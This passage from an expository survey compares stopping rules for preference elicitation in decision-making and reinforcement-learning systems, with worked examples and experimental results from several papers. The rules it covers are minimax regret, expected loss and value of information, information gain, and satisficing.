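where f is the current minimax regret policy, g is its worst rival and the gap is the width of the interval. Suppose one reward has a gap of 10 but neither policy visits it more than 0.1 times, and another has a gap of 2 but f visits it 5 times. Their scores are 1 and 10, so the current-solution rule asks about the second and the halve-largest-gap rule about the first. If neither policy ever visits a state, its reward can't affect the difference between them.

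As in one-off problems, halving the largest gap lowers the bound at a known rate, so the system can work out in advance how many questions it needs. Let Δ be the widest remaining gap, and let f be the best policy when every reward is at its midpoint. No true reward is more than Δ/2 from its midpoint, and the counts of f and of any rival each add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

max regret(f) ≤ (Δ/2) × 2/(1 − γ) = Δ/(1 − γ).

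With γ = 0.95 and 50 rewards that each lie between 0 and 1, four rounds of halving take 200 questions. They reduce every gap to 1/16 and max regret to at most 1.25, while the best policy could be worth up to 20. Minimax regret elicitation doesn't generally let us predict how many questions it will need. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that Boutilier's approach bounds the regret after the questions but doesn't bound the number of questions in advance.

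Questions about single rewards are also hard to answer because, as Regan and Boutilier acknowledge, people may confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a route to other states. Comparing two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) avoids this because each trajectory includes what happens next. The answer is still a linear constraint, with the trajectories' discounted visit counts in place of the features, so the minimax regret algorithm doesn't need to change.

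The choice of question does need to change, because one answer now constrains many rewards jointly and there is no single interval to halve. Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards. If a reward function r fits all the answers, so does 2r, which doubles every regret. Either the initial bounds or a convention, such as weights that add up to 1, has to fix the scale. Trajectories can also contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so Regan and Boutilier suggest showing people a count of the events that matter. They left comparisons of this kind for later work.

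### What the experiments found

The first test used 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. Under the current-solution rule, max regret reached zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. The system found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 queries but needed more to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

The current-solution rule reduced regret faster than halving the largest gap did, without learning much about the reward function as a whole. At the end, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% when halving the largest gap. Across the 20 problems, the current-solution rule asked no questions about most of the 1,000 rewards and as many as eight about a few.

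Minimax regret also did better than maximin in these tests, both on regret and, except at the very start, on worst-case value, which is what maximin maximises. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to minimax regret directing questions towards more relevant rewards, which left the system less uncertain about them. This supports using minimax regret to choose questions, but it is weaker evidence about which rule should make the final choice from the same information.

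In the second test, a system divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. There were 90 states, 10 actions and 900 rewards. The bound on regret was almost zero after 200 queries. Regan and Boutilier computed it with the linear relaxation, so it is an estimate and not guaranteed, but the true regret also fell almost to zero. The queries concerned about 107 different rewards, or 12% of the total, compared with 68% when maximin guided the queries. Fewer queries would be valuable here even though no person answers them, because the servers would need heavy computation to work out each answer.

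Both results assume error-free answers. A hundred questions is also a lot to ask a person about a problem with 10 states. The random problems were a hard case because each reward was independent of the others, so an answer about one gave no information about the rest. When rewards depend on a few features, there are fewer unknowns to ask about.

### Listing the policies that could be best

A year later, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) replaced the slow subproblem. A policy is nondominated if it is the best one for at least one reward function in F. The worst rival is always the best policy for some reward function, so it is nondominated. Among the three plans, A and B are nondominated and C is not, so the algorithm never needs to consider C as a rival. With a full list of nondominated policies, it can solve one small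 linear program per policy and keep the largest regret. On very small problems, this took roughly a tenth of the time of the mixed-integer version.

To build the list, their πWitness algorithm starts with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. It changes that policy's action in one state, then searches F for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for that reward function. It stops when no single change to any policy on the list leads to a new policy.

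The length of the list depends mainly on the number of unknown reward parameters. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, the average number of nondominated policies grew only from about 3 to 11 as the number of states rose from 4 to 64. With 64 states and more reward parameters, it grew much faster:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies (average) | Time to list them (average) |
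|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Oh and Kim later found a faster way to list the nondominated policies, though the list is just as long. Each nondominated policy is best in its own region of F, and their algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of these policies.

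The system can do this work before it meets the person, and part of the list may be enough. Suppose that, for every reward function in F, the best policy on a partial list is at most ε worse than the best policy overall. Then for any policy f,

max regret(f) ≤ (max regret of f against the listed policies) + ε,

because leaving a rival off the list can hide at most ε of regret. In problems with 256 states and 6 reward parameters, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2%, and each calculation took less than 0.4 seconds on average. But πWitness did not supply a value for ε, so a system could not turn this accuracy into a guarantee.

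*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) filled that gap with an algorithm that divides F into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within a region, the shortfall from the true best policy is greatest at a corner, so the algorithm can find ε by checking the corners. It then adds the best policy for the worst corner to the list. The system stops asking when minimax regret against the listed policies, plus ε, is no greater than the tolerance. Unlike the linear relaxation, this sum is an upper bound on the true minimax regret.

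The person's answers can also shorten the list. As F shrinks, some policies are no longer best for any remaining reward function, and the system can replace them with more useful ones. For example, if the person answers "A" to "A or B?", the system can drop plan B.

Regan and Boutilier tried this on a simulated assistant with 12 unknown reward parameters, which guides a person with dementia through a 14-step task, such as washing hands, by giving prompts or calling a caregiver. To keep each regret calculation under a second, the system used a list of fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, which it had ten seconds to update while it waited for each answer. It reached the optimal policy after about 60 queries. When the list was fixed, the bound on regret stopped falling after about 40 queries, at roughly 18% of its initial value. More questions could not have helped much at that point,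 because the remaining error came from the policies missing from the list.

### Comparing whole paths and policies

Wilde and colleagues applied regret to the comparison queries robots commonly use. Their robot shows the person two paths, each of which is best for some plausible set of weights. It chooses the pair with the largest total regret, which is the regret of taking the first path when the second is best plus the regret of taking the second when the first is best. To allow for wrong answers, it multiplies this sum by the probability of each set of weights given the answers so far. The exact problem is again non-convex, so for the driving tasks the robot draws 200 random sets of weights and picks from the 40,000 pairs of their best paths.

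They compared these questions with ones chosen by mutual information, over ten questions each. On a simple driving task with four features, the two methods did about equally well. On a version with more features, the regret method's median path error was close to zero after eight questions, while the mutual-information method's was still about 5% after ten. In a navigation task with 19 weights, the regret method found the best path in nearly all trials within five questions, although neither method learned the weights well.

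The regret questions were also easier to answer. On the simple driving task, simulated users had an average 94% probability of picking the truly better path, compared with 84% for the mutual-information questions. The two paths in a regret question differ a lot in value, which makes an error less likely under a noisy-choice model. There was no user study to test whether real people also find these questions easier.

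The robot asks a fixed number of questions and then takes the path that is best for the average weights, so these experiments test regret only as a way to choose questions. The robot arm in Merker and colleagues (2026) still chooses its comparisons by mutual information instead of regret.

All the methods so far choose one question at a time. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, plan several together. Their main example is a homelessness agency in Los Angeles that must choose a policy for allocating scarce housing. Each candidate policy has attributes such as fairness and efficiency, which the researchers estimate from historical data, and the agency's staff compare pairs of policies. The method looks for the questions that leave the final recommendation with the smallest max regret even if the answers are as unhelpful as possible:

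min over questions, max over answers, min over recommendations, max over w, of regret.

In the offline version, the system fixes all the questions in advance, which suits paper questionnaires and studies that compare people's answers. In the online version, it solves a series of offline problems and adapts to each answer. Wang and Boutilier encountered a problem where every available question had some answer that left the bound unchanged. Looking several questions ahead helps with this because two answers together can lower the bound even if neither would alone.

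The disadvantage is the amount of computation, because the exact program grows exponentially with the number of questions. Ten questions with two possible answers each have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and twenty have more than a million. For regret, the program also requires a list of all possible recommendations. On synthetic data, Vayanos and colleagues report lower worst-case regret than earlier methods achieved.

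They also relax the assumption of error-free answers. A preference for x over y then implies only that w·(x − y) ≥ −e, where the error e can differ between answers but the total error must stay within a fixed budget. A small mistake therefore doesn't necessarily remove the true w from the feasible set. A larger budget protects against more error but leaves a larger feasible set, and so a higher bound.

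### How far exact computation can go

Finding a minimax regret policy when the rewards lie in a polytope is NP-hard, a result that Regan and Boutilier credit to Xu and Mannor. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem can be harder still when the options are discrete, such as routes or schedules, and their costs lie in intervals. *Linear Objective Problems* (2026) proves that the minimax regret versions of a broad class of hard minimisation problems are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that involve deciding whether some choice holds up against every possible response. Most theorists expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder than anything in NP.

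Slow computation makes users wait a long time between questions. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason to avoid minimax regret, along with the rule's assumption that users answer without error.

The exact answer is easy to compute if F is a short list of reward functions instead of a polytope and the policy may choose actions at random. The system can solve an ordinary MDP for each reward function, add one constraint for each to the master program, and then solve that program once as a linear program.

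The problem becomes hard again if the policy can't randomize and the transition probabilities may also differ between candidate MDPs. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that this version is NP-hard even for a finite list of candidates. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of MDPs, one for each clause. A policy sets each variable to true or false, and it has zero regret in every MDP only if those values satisfy every clause.

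The KAPS algorithm searches through partial policies and discards any that cannot beat the best policy found so far. Within a five-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier mixed-integer method. It also solved maintenance problems with about 500 states, and others with 100 candidate MDPs, within about 100 seconds. However, a problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. On a grid puzzle with only 64 states and 5 candidate MDPs, KAPS still had a 20% gap between its best policy and its lower bound when time ran out.

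KAPS can also compute several policies, for cases where the system will learn the true MDP just before it acts. Adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition on all six benchmarks, and eliminated it on two. In those two cases, the system would only have to find out which of the two policies to use, though KAPS has no step for asking questions.

Other methods are approximate. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) keeps a changing population of candidate weights, finds a good solution for each, and uses minimax regret to choose which of those solutions to ask the user to compare. It needed at most 25 questions to plan tours of 300 cities with 7 objectives, while an exact method in the paper's comparison may need exponentially many. But RIGA calculates regret only against the solutions from its population, so a low value doesn't rule out a much better tour outside that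 set.

The largest problems so far come from training language models, where the options are all the responses that a model could give to a prompt. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat each complete response as one action and assume that the learned scores for each prompt may be wrong by a limited total amount. The adversary may choose the errors for each prompt separately, so the problem splits into one small problem per prompt. Regan and Boutilier did not give their adversary this freedom across time steps. It simplifies the calculation, but the method then also guards against combinations of errors that perhaps no single reward function could produce.

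For each prompt, the worst case has an exact formula. The adversary puts the whole error on one response with a high score that the model rarely gives. Suppose two responses have scores of 1 and 0.9, and the total error can be up to 0.2. A model that always gives the first has a max regret of 0.1, because the true value of the second could be 1.1. Giving the second response a quarter of the time reduces max regret to 0.075.

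In training, the method approximates this by adding a bonus to the scores of some responses. Wang, Liu and Blanchet measured the results with a separate reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. Their method's highest score during training was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training method, and 0.79 for a method that maximised worst-case value. The method can reduce the harm from errors in a learned reward model, but it takes the human comparisons as given, so it has no rule for when to collect more answers.

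## The case for expected loss: ask while the answer is worth its cost

Minimax regret gives a reward function that one person in a hundred has the same weight as one that nearly everybody has. Suppose records show that 99 out of every 100 people who need one of the three plans have w = 1, and the other has w = 0. Plan A is best for the 99 and loses 6 for the other person. A minimax regret system with a tolerance below 6 asks all 100 people "A or B?". If answering is as bad for each person as a loss of 0.1, the questions cause a total loss of 10 and prevent a loss of 6.

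People who favour expected loss think a system should consider both how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. Here the expected loss of A is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than a question costs, so the system takes A without asking. If the one person stood to lose 600, the expected loss would be 6 and the system would ask everyone.

They also think that a question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change what the system does. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) traces this idea to Ronald Howard, who in 1966 defined the value of information as the reward that a decision maker would give up to have all uncertainty removed, for example by a clairvoyant. A real question usually removes only part of the uncertainty. Its value of information is

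VOI(q) = Σ over answers r of P(r) × max over a of E[V(a, w) | r] − max over a of E[V(a, w)],

where E is the average over the system's beliefs about w. The sum is the value the system can expect if it hears the answer and then picks the best plan, and the last term is the value it can expect if it picks now.

If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, plan A is worth 6 on average, B 4 and C 3.5, so a system that can't ask takes A. Now say the system can ask "A or B?" and the person answers without error. The answer is "B" with probability 0.375, and B is then worth 6.5 on average. The answer is "A" with probability 0.625, and A is then worth 7.5 on average. Asking raises the expected value from 6 to 7.125, so the question is worth 1.125. Asking whether w is above 0.8 is worth nothing, because A is still the best plan on average after either answer.

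### A prior from earlier patients

Calculating expected loss requires a prior over users' utility functions, and Boutilier and colleagues doubted that anyone could construct a reasonable one for a wide class of users. For medicine, Chajewska and colleagues proposed building the next patient's prior from the utility functions that many medical centres already collect from patients to weigh the costs and benefits of new treatments.

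Chajewska and colleagues applied this to prenatal testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. A pregnant woman could have either of two tests or neither, and could decide after the result whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raised the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one was more accurate and available earlier. Clinicians often used a single utility function for all patients, which had led to a recommendation that every woman over 35 should have a test. The researchers found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

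Their model has 108 possible outcomes, each with a utility between 0 (the worst outcome) and 1 (the best). The system works as follows:

1. It starts with the distribution of utilities among earlier patients.
2. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility. This is no harder than with a known utility function, because only the average utility of each outcome matters.
3. It estimates the expected loss of that strategy by drawing many utility functions from the distribution, finding the best strategy for each and averaging the shortfalls. If the result is below a threshold, it stops and recommends the strategy.
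4. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and goes back to step 2.

Each question offers a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability s and the worst one otherwise. If a woman takes the certain outcome, her utility for it is above s. Although s can take infinitely many values, Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable s is always one at which two strategies tie. Similarly, with the three plans, a question that splits the range of w at 0.375, where A and B tie, is worth 1.125, while one that splits it at 0.5 is worth 1.

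They tested the system on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women. They built the prior from four fifths of the records and treated the rest as new patients. The ranges below cover women of different ages.

| Threshold for expected loss | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average actual loss | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
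| 0.02 | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

These are very few questions for 108 outcomes. They were also fairly easy, since the first one was on average 0.41 from the point where the woman would have found the two options equally good. The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the system seldom stopped too early.

The last column shows that individual patients can lose much more than the threshold, which limits only the average loss. With a threshold of 0.02, one woman lost 0.087, and with the looser threshold someone lost 0.28, over a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. A minimax regret system with a tolerance of 0.02 would have prevented losses this large if the patients' answers were correct, but it would probably have had to ask many more questions.

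The test also favoured the prior. The new patients came from the same study as the old ones, and their answers were consistent because they were taken from records. With only 51 records, Chajewska and colleagues had to treat the utilities of different outcomes as independent, although they thought many were probably correlated.

Averaging over different people's utility functions raises a further difficulty, which Boutilier mentions in a footnote. As with minimax regret, a person's answers don't fix the scale of that person's utilities, so an average over several people depends on how we line up their scales. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 is one convention, and others can lead to different decisions. In the example with 100 people, doubling all values for the person with w = 0 raises the expected loss of A from 0.06 to 0.12, so a question that costs 0.1 becomes worth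 asking.

### What the expected loss measures

Since the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, we can split the expected loss of an action into two terms:

expected loss(a) = E[max over b of V(b, w)] − E[V(a, w)].

The first term is the same for every action, so minimising expected loss and maximising expected utility are the same rule. For the same reason, expected loss avoids the menu dependence of minimax regret. Adding plan D to the menu raises the expected losses of A and C by the same amount, so it can't change which of them the system prefers.

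Now let L(p) be the smallest expected loss that any action achieves when the system's beliefs are p:

L(p) = E[max over b of V(b, w)] − max over a of E[V(a, w)].

The first term is the average value the system would get if a clairvoyant revealed w before it chose, and the second is the best it can do without help. L(p) is therefore the value of perfect information. With a uniform prior it is 7.125 − 6 = 1.125, so in this example one error-free answer to "A or B?" is worth as much as knowing w exactly. L(p) can't be negative, since a clairvoyant's client can always ignore the advice. (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a short proof for policies in a Markov decision process.)

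L(p) is also an upper bound on the value of any series of questions. Whatever the person answers, the system eventually takes some action, and for each w the value of that action is at most max over b of V(b, w). The average value of acting after the questions is therefore at most the first term of L(p), and the average value of acting without them is the second term. If every question costs more than L(p), no series of questions is worth its cost, and the system can stop asking without evaluating any of them.

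We can also compare L(p) with minimax regret. Suppose that p gives no weight to any w outside the feasible set F, and let a* be the action with the smallest max regret. Then

L(p) ≤ expected loss(a*) ≤ max regret(a*) = MMR(F).

The first step holds because L(p) is the smallest expected loss of any action, and the second because an average can't exceed a maximum. So if two systems have heard the same answers and use the same tolerance, the one using expected loss stops no later than the one using minimax regret. With a tolerance of 2 and a uniform prior, the expected-loss system takes plan A at once, while the minimax regret system must ask because its bound is 6. The earlier stop comes with a weaker guarantee, since A still loses 6 if w = 0.

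If the systems choose different questions, we can't use the inequality to tell which will finish first. The inequality can also fail when the system allows for wrong answers, because the posterior then gives some weight to values of w outside F.

### The prior that makes questions most valuable

If the system may choose at random, there is an exact relationship between minimax regret and the value of perfect information. Let m be a mixture of actions, such as A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375. The largest average regret that m can have for any single w is also the largest expected loss it can have under any prior on F. A prior can't produce an average above the maximum, but it can reach the maximum by putting all its weight on the worst w. So

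randomised MMR(F) = min over m of max over p of expected loss(m, p).

When values are weighted sums and F has flat sides, regret is always largest at a corner of F. Only the corners matter, and the problem becomes a finite game between the system, which chooses m, and an adversary, who chooses p. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in such a game it makes no difference who commits first, so we can swap the two operations:

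randomised MMR(F) = max over p of min over m of expected loss(m, p) = max over p of L(p).

The last step holds because randomising between actions can't lower expected loss once the prior is fixed. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses of its actions, so it can't be below the smallest of them.

Randomised minimax regret is therefore the largest value of perfect information that any prior on F can produce. For the three plans, that value is 3.75, the max regret of the best mixture. The least favourable prior, which puts probability 5/8 on w = 0 and 3/8 on w = 1, produces this value.

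The result implies that in this example, answers can't be worth more than 3.75 in total, whatever one believes about w and however many questions the system asks. Suppose "A or B?" costs 4, and the designer of a minimax regret system that can't randomise also sets its tolerance at 4. The system asks the question because its bound of 6 exceeds the tolerance, even though no beliefs about w could justify the cost.

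The least favourable prior also depends on which plans are available. Adding plan D changes the probabilities that make the value of perfect information largest from 5/8 and 3/8 to 1/2 each. A supporter of expected loss would object that a new plan is no evidence about what the person wants, so it shouldn't affect how likely we think each w is. A supporter of minimax regret can reply that nobody has to believe this prior, because it is a by-product of a worst-case calculation.

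### Thresholds, costs and looking ahead

Stopping at the threshold of Chajewska and colleagues can give a different result from stopping when no question is worth asking. This is because expected loss measures how much the system would gain from knowing the person's preferences fully, while the value of a question depends on what the person can tell the system.

Suppose a system keeps asking while its expected loss is above a threshold of 1, and the only available question is whether w is above 0.8. With a uniform prior, the expected loss is 1.125, so the system asks, even though neither answer can change its choice. A threshold can also make a system stop too soon. If the threshold is 1.2, the system takes plan A without asking "A or B?", even if that question costs only 0.01 and the answer would reduce the expected loss by 1.125. Comparing each question's value with its cost avoids both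 mistakes, but someone has to decide how much the person's time is worth.

The system also has to value the questions correctly, which is harder than applying the VOI formula, because the formula assumes that each question is the last. Chajewska and colleagues use it because considering every sequence of later questions and answers is intractable. Boutilier gives an example in which a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing, although several questions together would be well worth their cost.

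In the example, six outcomes form a ring. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person likes. For each pair, one decision leads to either of its two outcomes with equal probability. Another decision is safe, worth about 0.75 whatever the person likes.

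The right pair is worth 0.95, but a pair picked blindly is worth only 0.35 on average, so the safe option, worth 0.75, is best at the start. Suppose the system asks whether the person likes outcome 6. If the answer is yes, two pairs remain, and choosing either is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, which is still less than the safe option. If the answer is no, four pairs remain, and choosing one is worth even less. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has a value of zero and the system takes the safe option.

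However, two or three questions are enough to identify the pair, which raises the value from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier set the cost of a question at 0.02. If the answers are free of error, the questions cost about 0.05 on average for a gain of 0.2. (A threshold of 0.02 would keep the system from stopping here, but since every question has a value of zero, it would have no basis for choosing one.)

Boutilier's solution is to treat elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The system can either ask a question, which has a cost and gives it a possibly wrong answer, or make a decision, which ends the process. Let U(p) be the value of having beliefs p and acting as well as possible from then on, and let p_r be the beliefs after answer r. Then U(p) is the larger of

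- the value of deciding now: max over a of E[V(a, w)]
- the value of asking: max over q of { −c(q) + γ × Σ over r of P(r) U(p_r) }

where c(q) is the cost of question q and γ is a discount factor for delay. U appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of the questions it leads to. No separate stopping rule is necessary, because the system stops when deciding now is worth at least as much as asking.

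The equation is hard to solve because p can be any distribution over a continuous range of utility functions. Boutilier approximated U in advance, which took more than three hours on a 2002 computer for a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions. Choosing each question then took a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was loose enough that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

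A system can often avoid this calculation. If delay does no harm, asking is worth at least as much as the best single question and at most L(p). The system should therefore ask if some question is worth more than its cost, and stop if L(p) is below the cost of every question. It needs to plan ahead only when neither condition holds, as in Boutilier's example, where the best single question is worth 0, L(p) is 0.2 and a question costs 0.02.

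### Stopping when questions yield too little information

The robots of Bıyık and colleagues use a simpler measure. They score a question by the mutual information between the answer and w, in bits. One bit is what an error-free answer reveals when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The score is equal to the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew w. A question therefore scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy. The robot subtracts a cost from the score:

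net(q) = I(w; answer to q) − c(q).

Bıyık and colleagues' theorem is that the robot should stop if and only if net(q) is negative for every available question. In their proof, they consider a list of further questions. The answers may overlap, so together they give at most the sum of the information each would give alone. If each question's cost exceeds the information its answer would give alone, the cost of the whole list exceeds the information gained from it. If some question has a net score of zero or more, asking it loses nothing on average. If the theorem holds, the robot only needs to look one question ahead.

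But the proof covers only a list of questions that the robot fixes in advance, and the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. Suppose a person is equally likely to be any of four types. Asking whether the person is one of types 1 and 2 costs 1.05 bits and reveals 1 bit. Asking whether the person is type 1 costs 0.85 bits and reveals 0.81, because the answer is probably no, and the same is true of asking about type 3. Every question costs more than it reveals, so the robot stops. Yet it could first ask whether the person is one of types 1 and 2, then ask about type 1 if the answer is yes or type 3 if it is no. Together, the two answers would identify the exact type, revealing 2 bits for a cost of 1.9.

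Bıyık, Losey and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), that information gain is not "adaptive submodular", meaning that an answer can make a later question more informative. They mention this when discussing how well the robot chooses its questions, and they repeat the stopping theorem with the same proof.

A more basic weakness is that bits don't measure how much an answer improves the decision. With a uniform prior, asking whether w is above 0.5 reveals 1 bit and is worth 1, while asking "A or B?" reveals 0.95 bits but is worth 1.125, so a robot that maximises information asks the less useful question. It may also keep asking after the choice is settled. With error-free answers, it could halve the range of w forever, gaining one bit per question, and it would never stop if the cost per question were below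 1 bit. Under a noisy-choice model it eventually stops, because the options become too similar for the answers to reveal much.

How much this matters in practice depends on the task. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person and can take only four steps. Both plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise finds that it isn't worth asking about the reward in a state the agent can't avoid.

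Lindner and colleagues' method first picks the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals most about that difference. They tested it on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with 20 questions about how good short clips of movement were. For a swimming robot, the final regret was 2.4, compared with 13.3 for questions that maximised information about the reward function and 11.8 for random ones. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. Maximising information about the reward did worse than asking at random in both cases because it led to questions about parts of the corridor that didn't matter.

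The results were less striking elsewhere. Maximising information did almost as well on a simple driving task with comparison queries. On a set of standard movement tasks, the new method did better on average but did worse than random questions on a few of them. The new method also needed up to 40 hours of computing in the corridor tests, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

A robot that stops according to net(q) also needs a cost for human effort, measured in bits, and there is no obvious way to set it. Bıyık and colleagues used a constant plus a term that was lower when the two options differed mainly in one feature. To set the constant, they simulated 100 users, noted when the robot's estimate of w levelled off, and averaged the values that would have made the robot stop there. On 100 new simulated users, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus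 total cost was highest. This shows that the rule works once the cost is right, but they based the cost on the robot's learning curve, not on any measure of people's time or effort.

Even a well-chosen value per bit would not carry over to decisions with different stakes. If every plan were worth a thousand times as much, an error-free answer to "A or B?" would be worth 1,125 instead of 1.125, but it would still reveal 0.95 bits. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes this point about self-driving cars that act partly to learn about other drivers, and proposes scoring actions by the expected gain in reward. That gain grows with the stakes and is small when there is little left to gain, even if the car is still very uncertain.

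Information gain remains popular because it is easy to compute and often works well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared three ways of choosing questions for neural-network reward models, and information gain performed best overall. But the comparison measured how well the models predicted people's preferences, not how good the resulting decisions were, and none of the three methods took the decision into account.

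Learning more than the current decision requires can also make sense if the system will face other decisions later. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may produce a reward model that generalises poorly, because the method ignores whatever doesn't matter in the current environment. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) suggest a compromise in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The designer defines what makes two reward functions similar, for example that they rank a set of behaviours in the same order. Those behaviours can come from the setting where the robot will eventually work. The robot then asks the question that it expects will make the remaining plausible reward functions most similar, which avoids questions about differences that wouldn't show up in that setting. In tests where the setting changed after learning, this method did up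 to 85% better than choosing questions by information gain.

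## The case for satisficing: stop when an option is good enough

Minimax regret and expected loss both compare a plan with the best one available, so the system needs some idea of how good the best one is. Satisficing, in its original form, requires only a threshold for what is good enough. If the person says that any plan worth at least 3 will do, the system can take plan C, which is worth 3.5 for every w, without asking a question or looking at A and B.

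The economist Herbert Simon made the case for satisficing in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economic theory assumed that rational people could put a value on every possible outcome and, in most versions, a probability as well. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does, or could do, these calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that people often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

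Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen further moves, eight for each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but by looking only for a clearly winning position, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

People prefer more to less, which is an obvious objection to satisficing. Someone who would sell a house for $15,000 is happy with $16,000 but happier with $25,000. One of Simon's answers is that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then needs a lowest acceptable price. Simon shows that the best one to set is the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offer and choosing well from then on.

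Suppose each day's offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must accept the third if they reject the first two. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the acceptance price on the second day. Half of the second day's offers are higher than that, with an average of $17,500, and the other half of the time the seller waits for the third offer. Reaching the second day is therefore worth $16,250 on average, which is the acceptance price on the first day. With these acceptance prices, satisficing maximises the expected price.

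But this calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers, which few sellers have. Simon thinks most start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. An elicitation system has a similar problem. It could use Boutilier's POMDP to calculate exactly when to stop asking if it had a reliable prior, a value for the time each question takes and enough computing power. Simon's point about limited computation applies less to a modern computer than to someone selling a house in 1955, but more computing power doesn't provide a reliable prior or the value of a person's time.

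### Three rules called satisficing

Researchers use "satisficing" for at least three different stopping rules. Let k be the aspiration level, ε the tolerance for loss and α the chance of failure that the designer will accept. The system may stop and take action a if

- guaranteed value: V(a, w) ≥ k for every w in F
- probable value: P(V(a, w) ≥ k) ≥ 1 − α
- probable loss: P(regret(a, w) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

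Simon's rule is the guaranteed-value rule. With an aspiration level of 3, it selects plan C at once, although C is always 1.5 to 6.5 worse than the best plan.

If the aspiration level is 5, no plan is certain to reach it, so the system has to ask. Asking whether the person prefers A or B is enough, because the plan they prefer will be worth at least 5.

The probable-value rule can avoid this question. Suppose the system needs only a 60% chance of reaching a value of 5, and every w is equally likely. Plan A is worth at least 5 when w is 0.375 or more. The probability of that is 0.625, so the system takes A immediately. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-Based Markov Decision Processes* recommends this kind of standard for one-off decisions, where a good average may matter little. The rule's weakness is that it ignores how far an action falls short of the target. Plan A gives the other 37.5%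 of people a value between 2 and 5, but the rule would still choose A if it were worth −1,000 to them.

Plan A's loss is within a tolerance of 2 when w is at least 0.25, so under the probable-loss rule it has a 75% chance of being close enough to the best plan. Requiring the loss to be within the tolerance for every w in F turns this into the δ rule for minimax regret. The δ rule is therefore also a kind of satisficing, one that limits the largest loss. The system of Chajewska and colleagues also stops when an option is good enough, but its threshold limits the average loss.

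When a plan is added, it matters whether the standard applies to value or to loss. Adding plan D (speed 0, care 12) lowers the chance that A is within 2 of the best plan from 75% to 60%, so a system that requires 70% would have taken A before but now has to ask. The chance that A is worth at least 5 stays at 62.5%. But a system with an aspiration level of 3 would accept plan C even if someone added a plan worth 100 to everybody.

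An aspiration level can also be too high. If the system needs a plan guaranteed to be worth at least 6 and the person has w = 0.4, the best plan is worth only 5.2, so no number of truthful answers will let the system stop. Similarly, *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports that a program that learns by trial and error never settles on an option if its aspiration level is too high.

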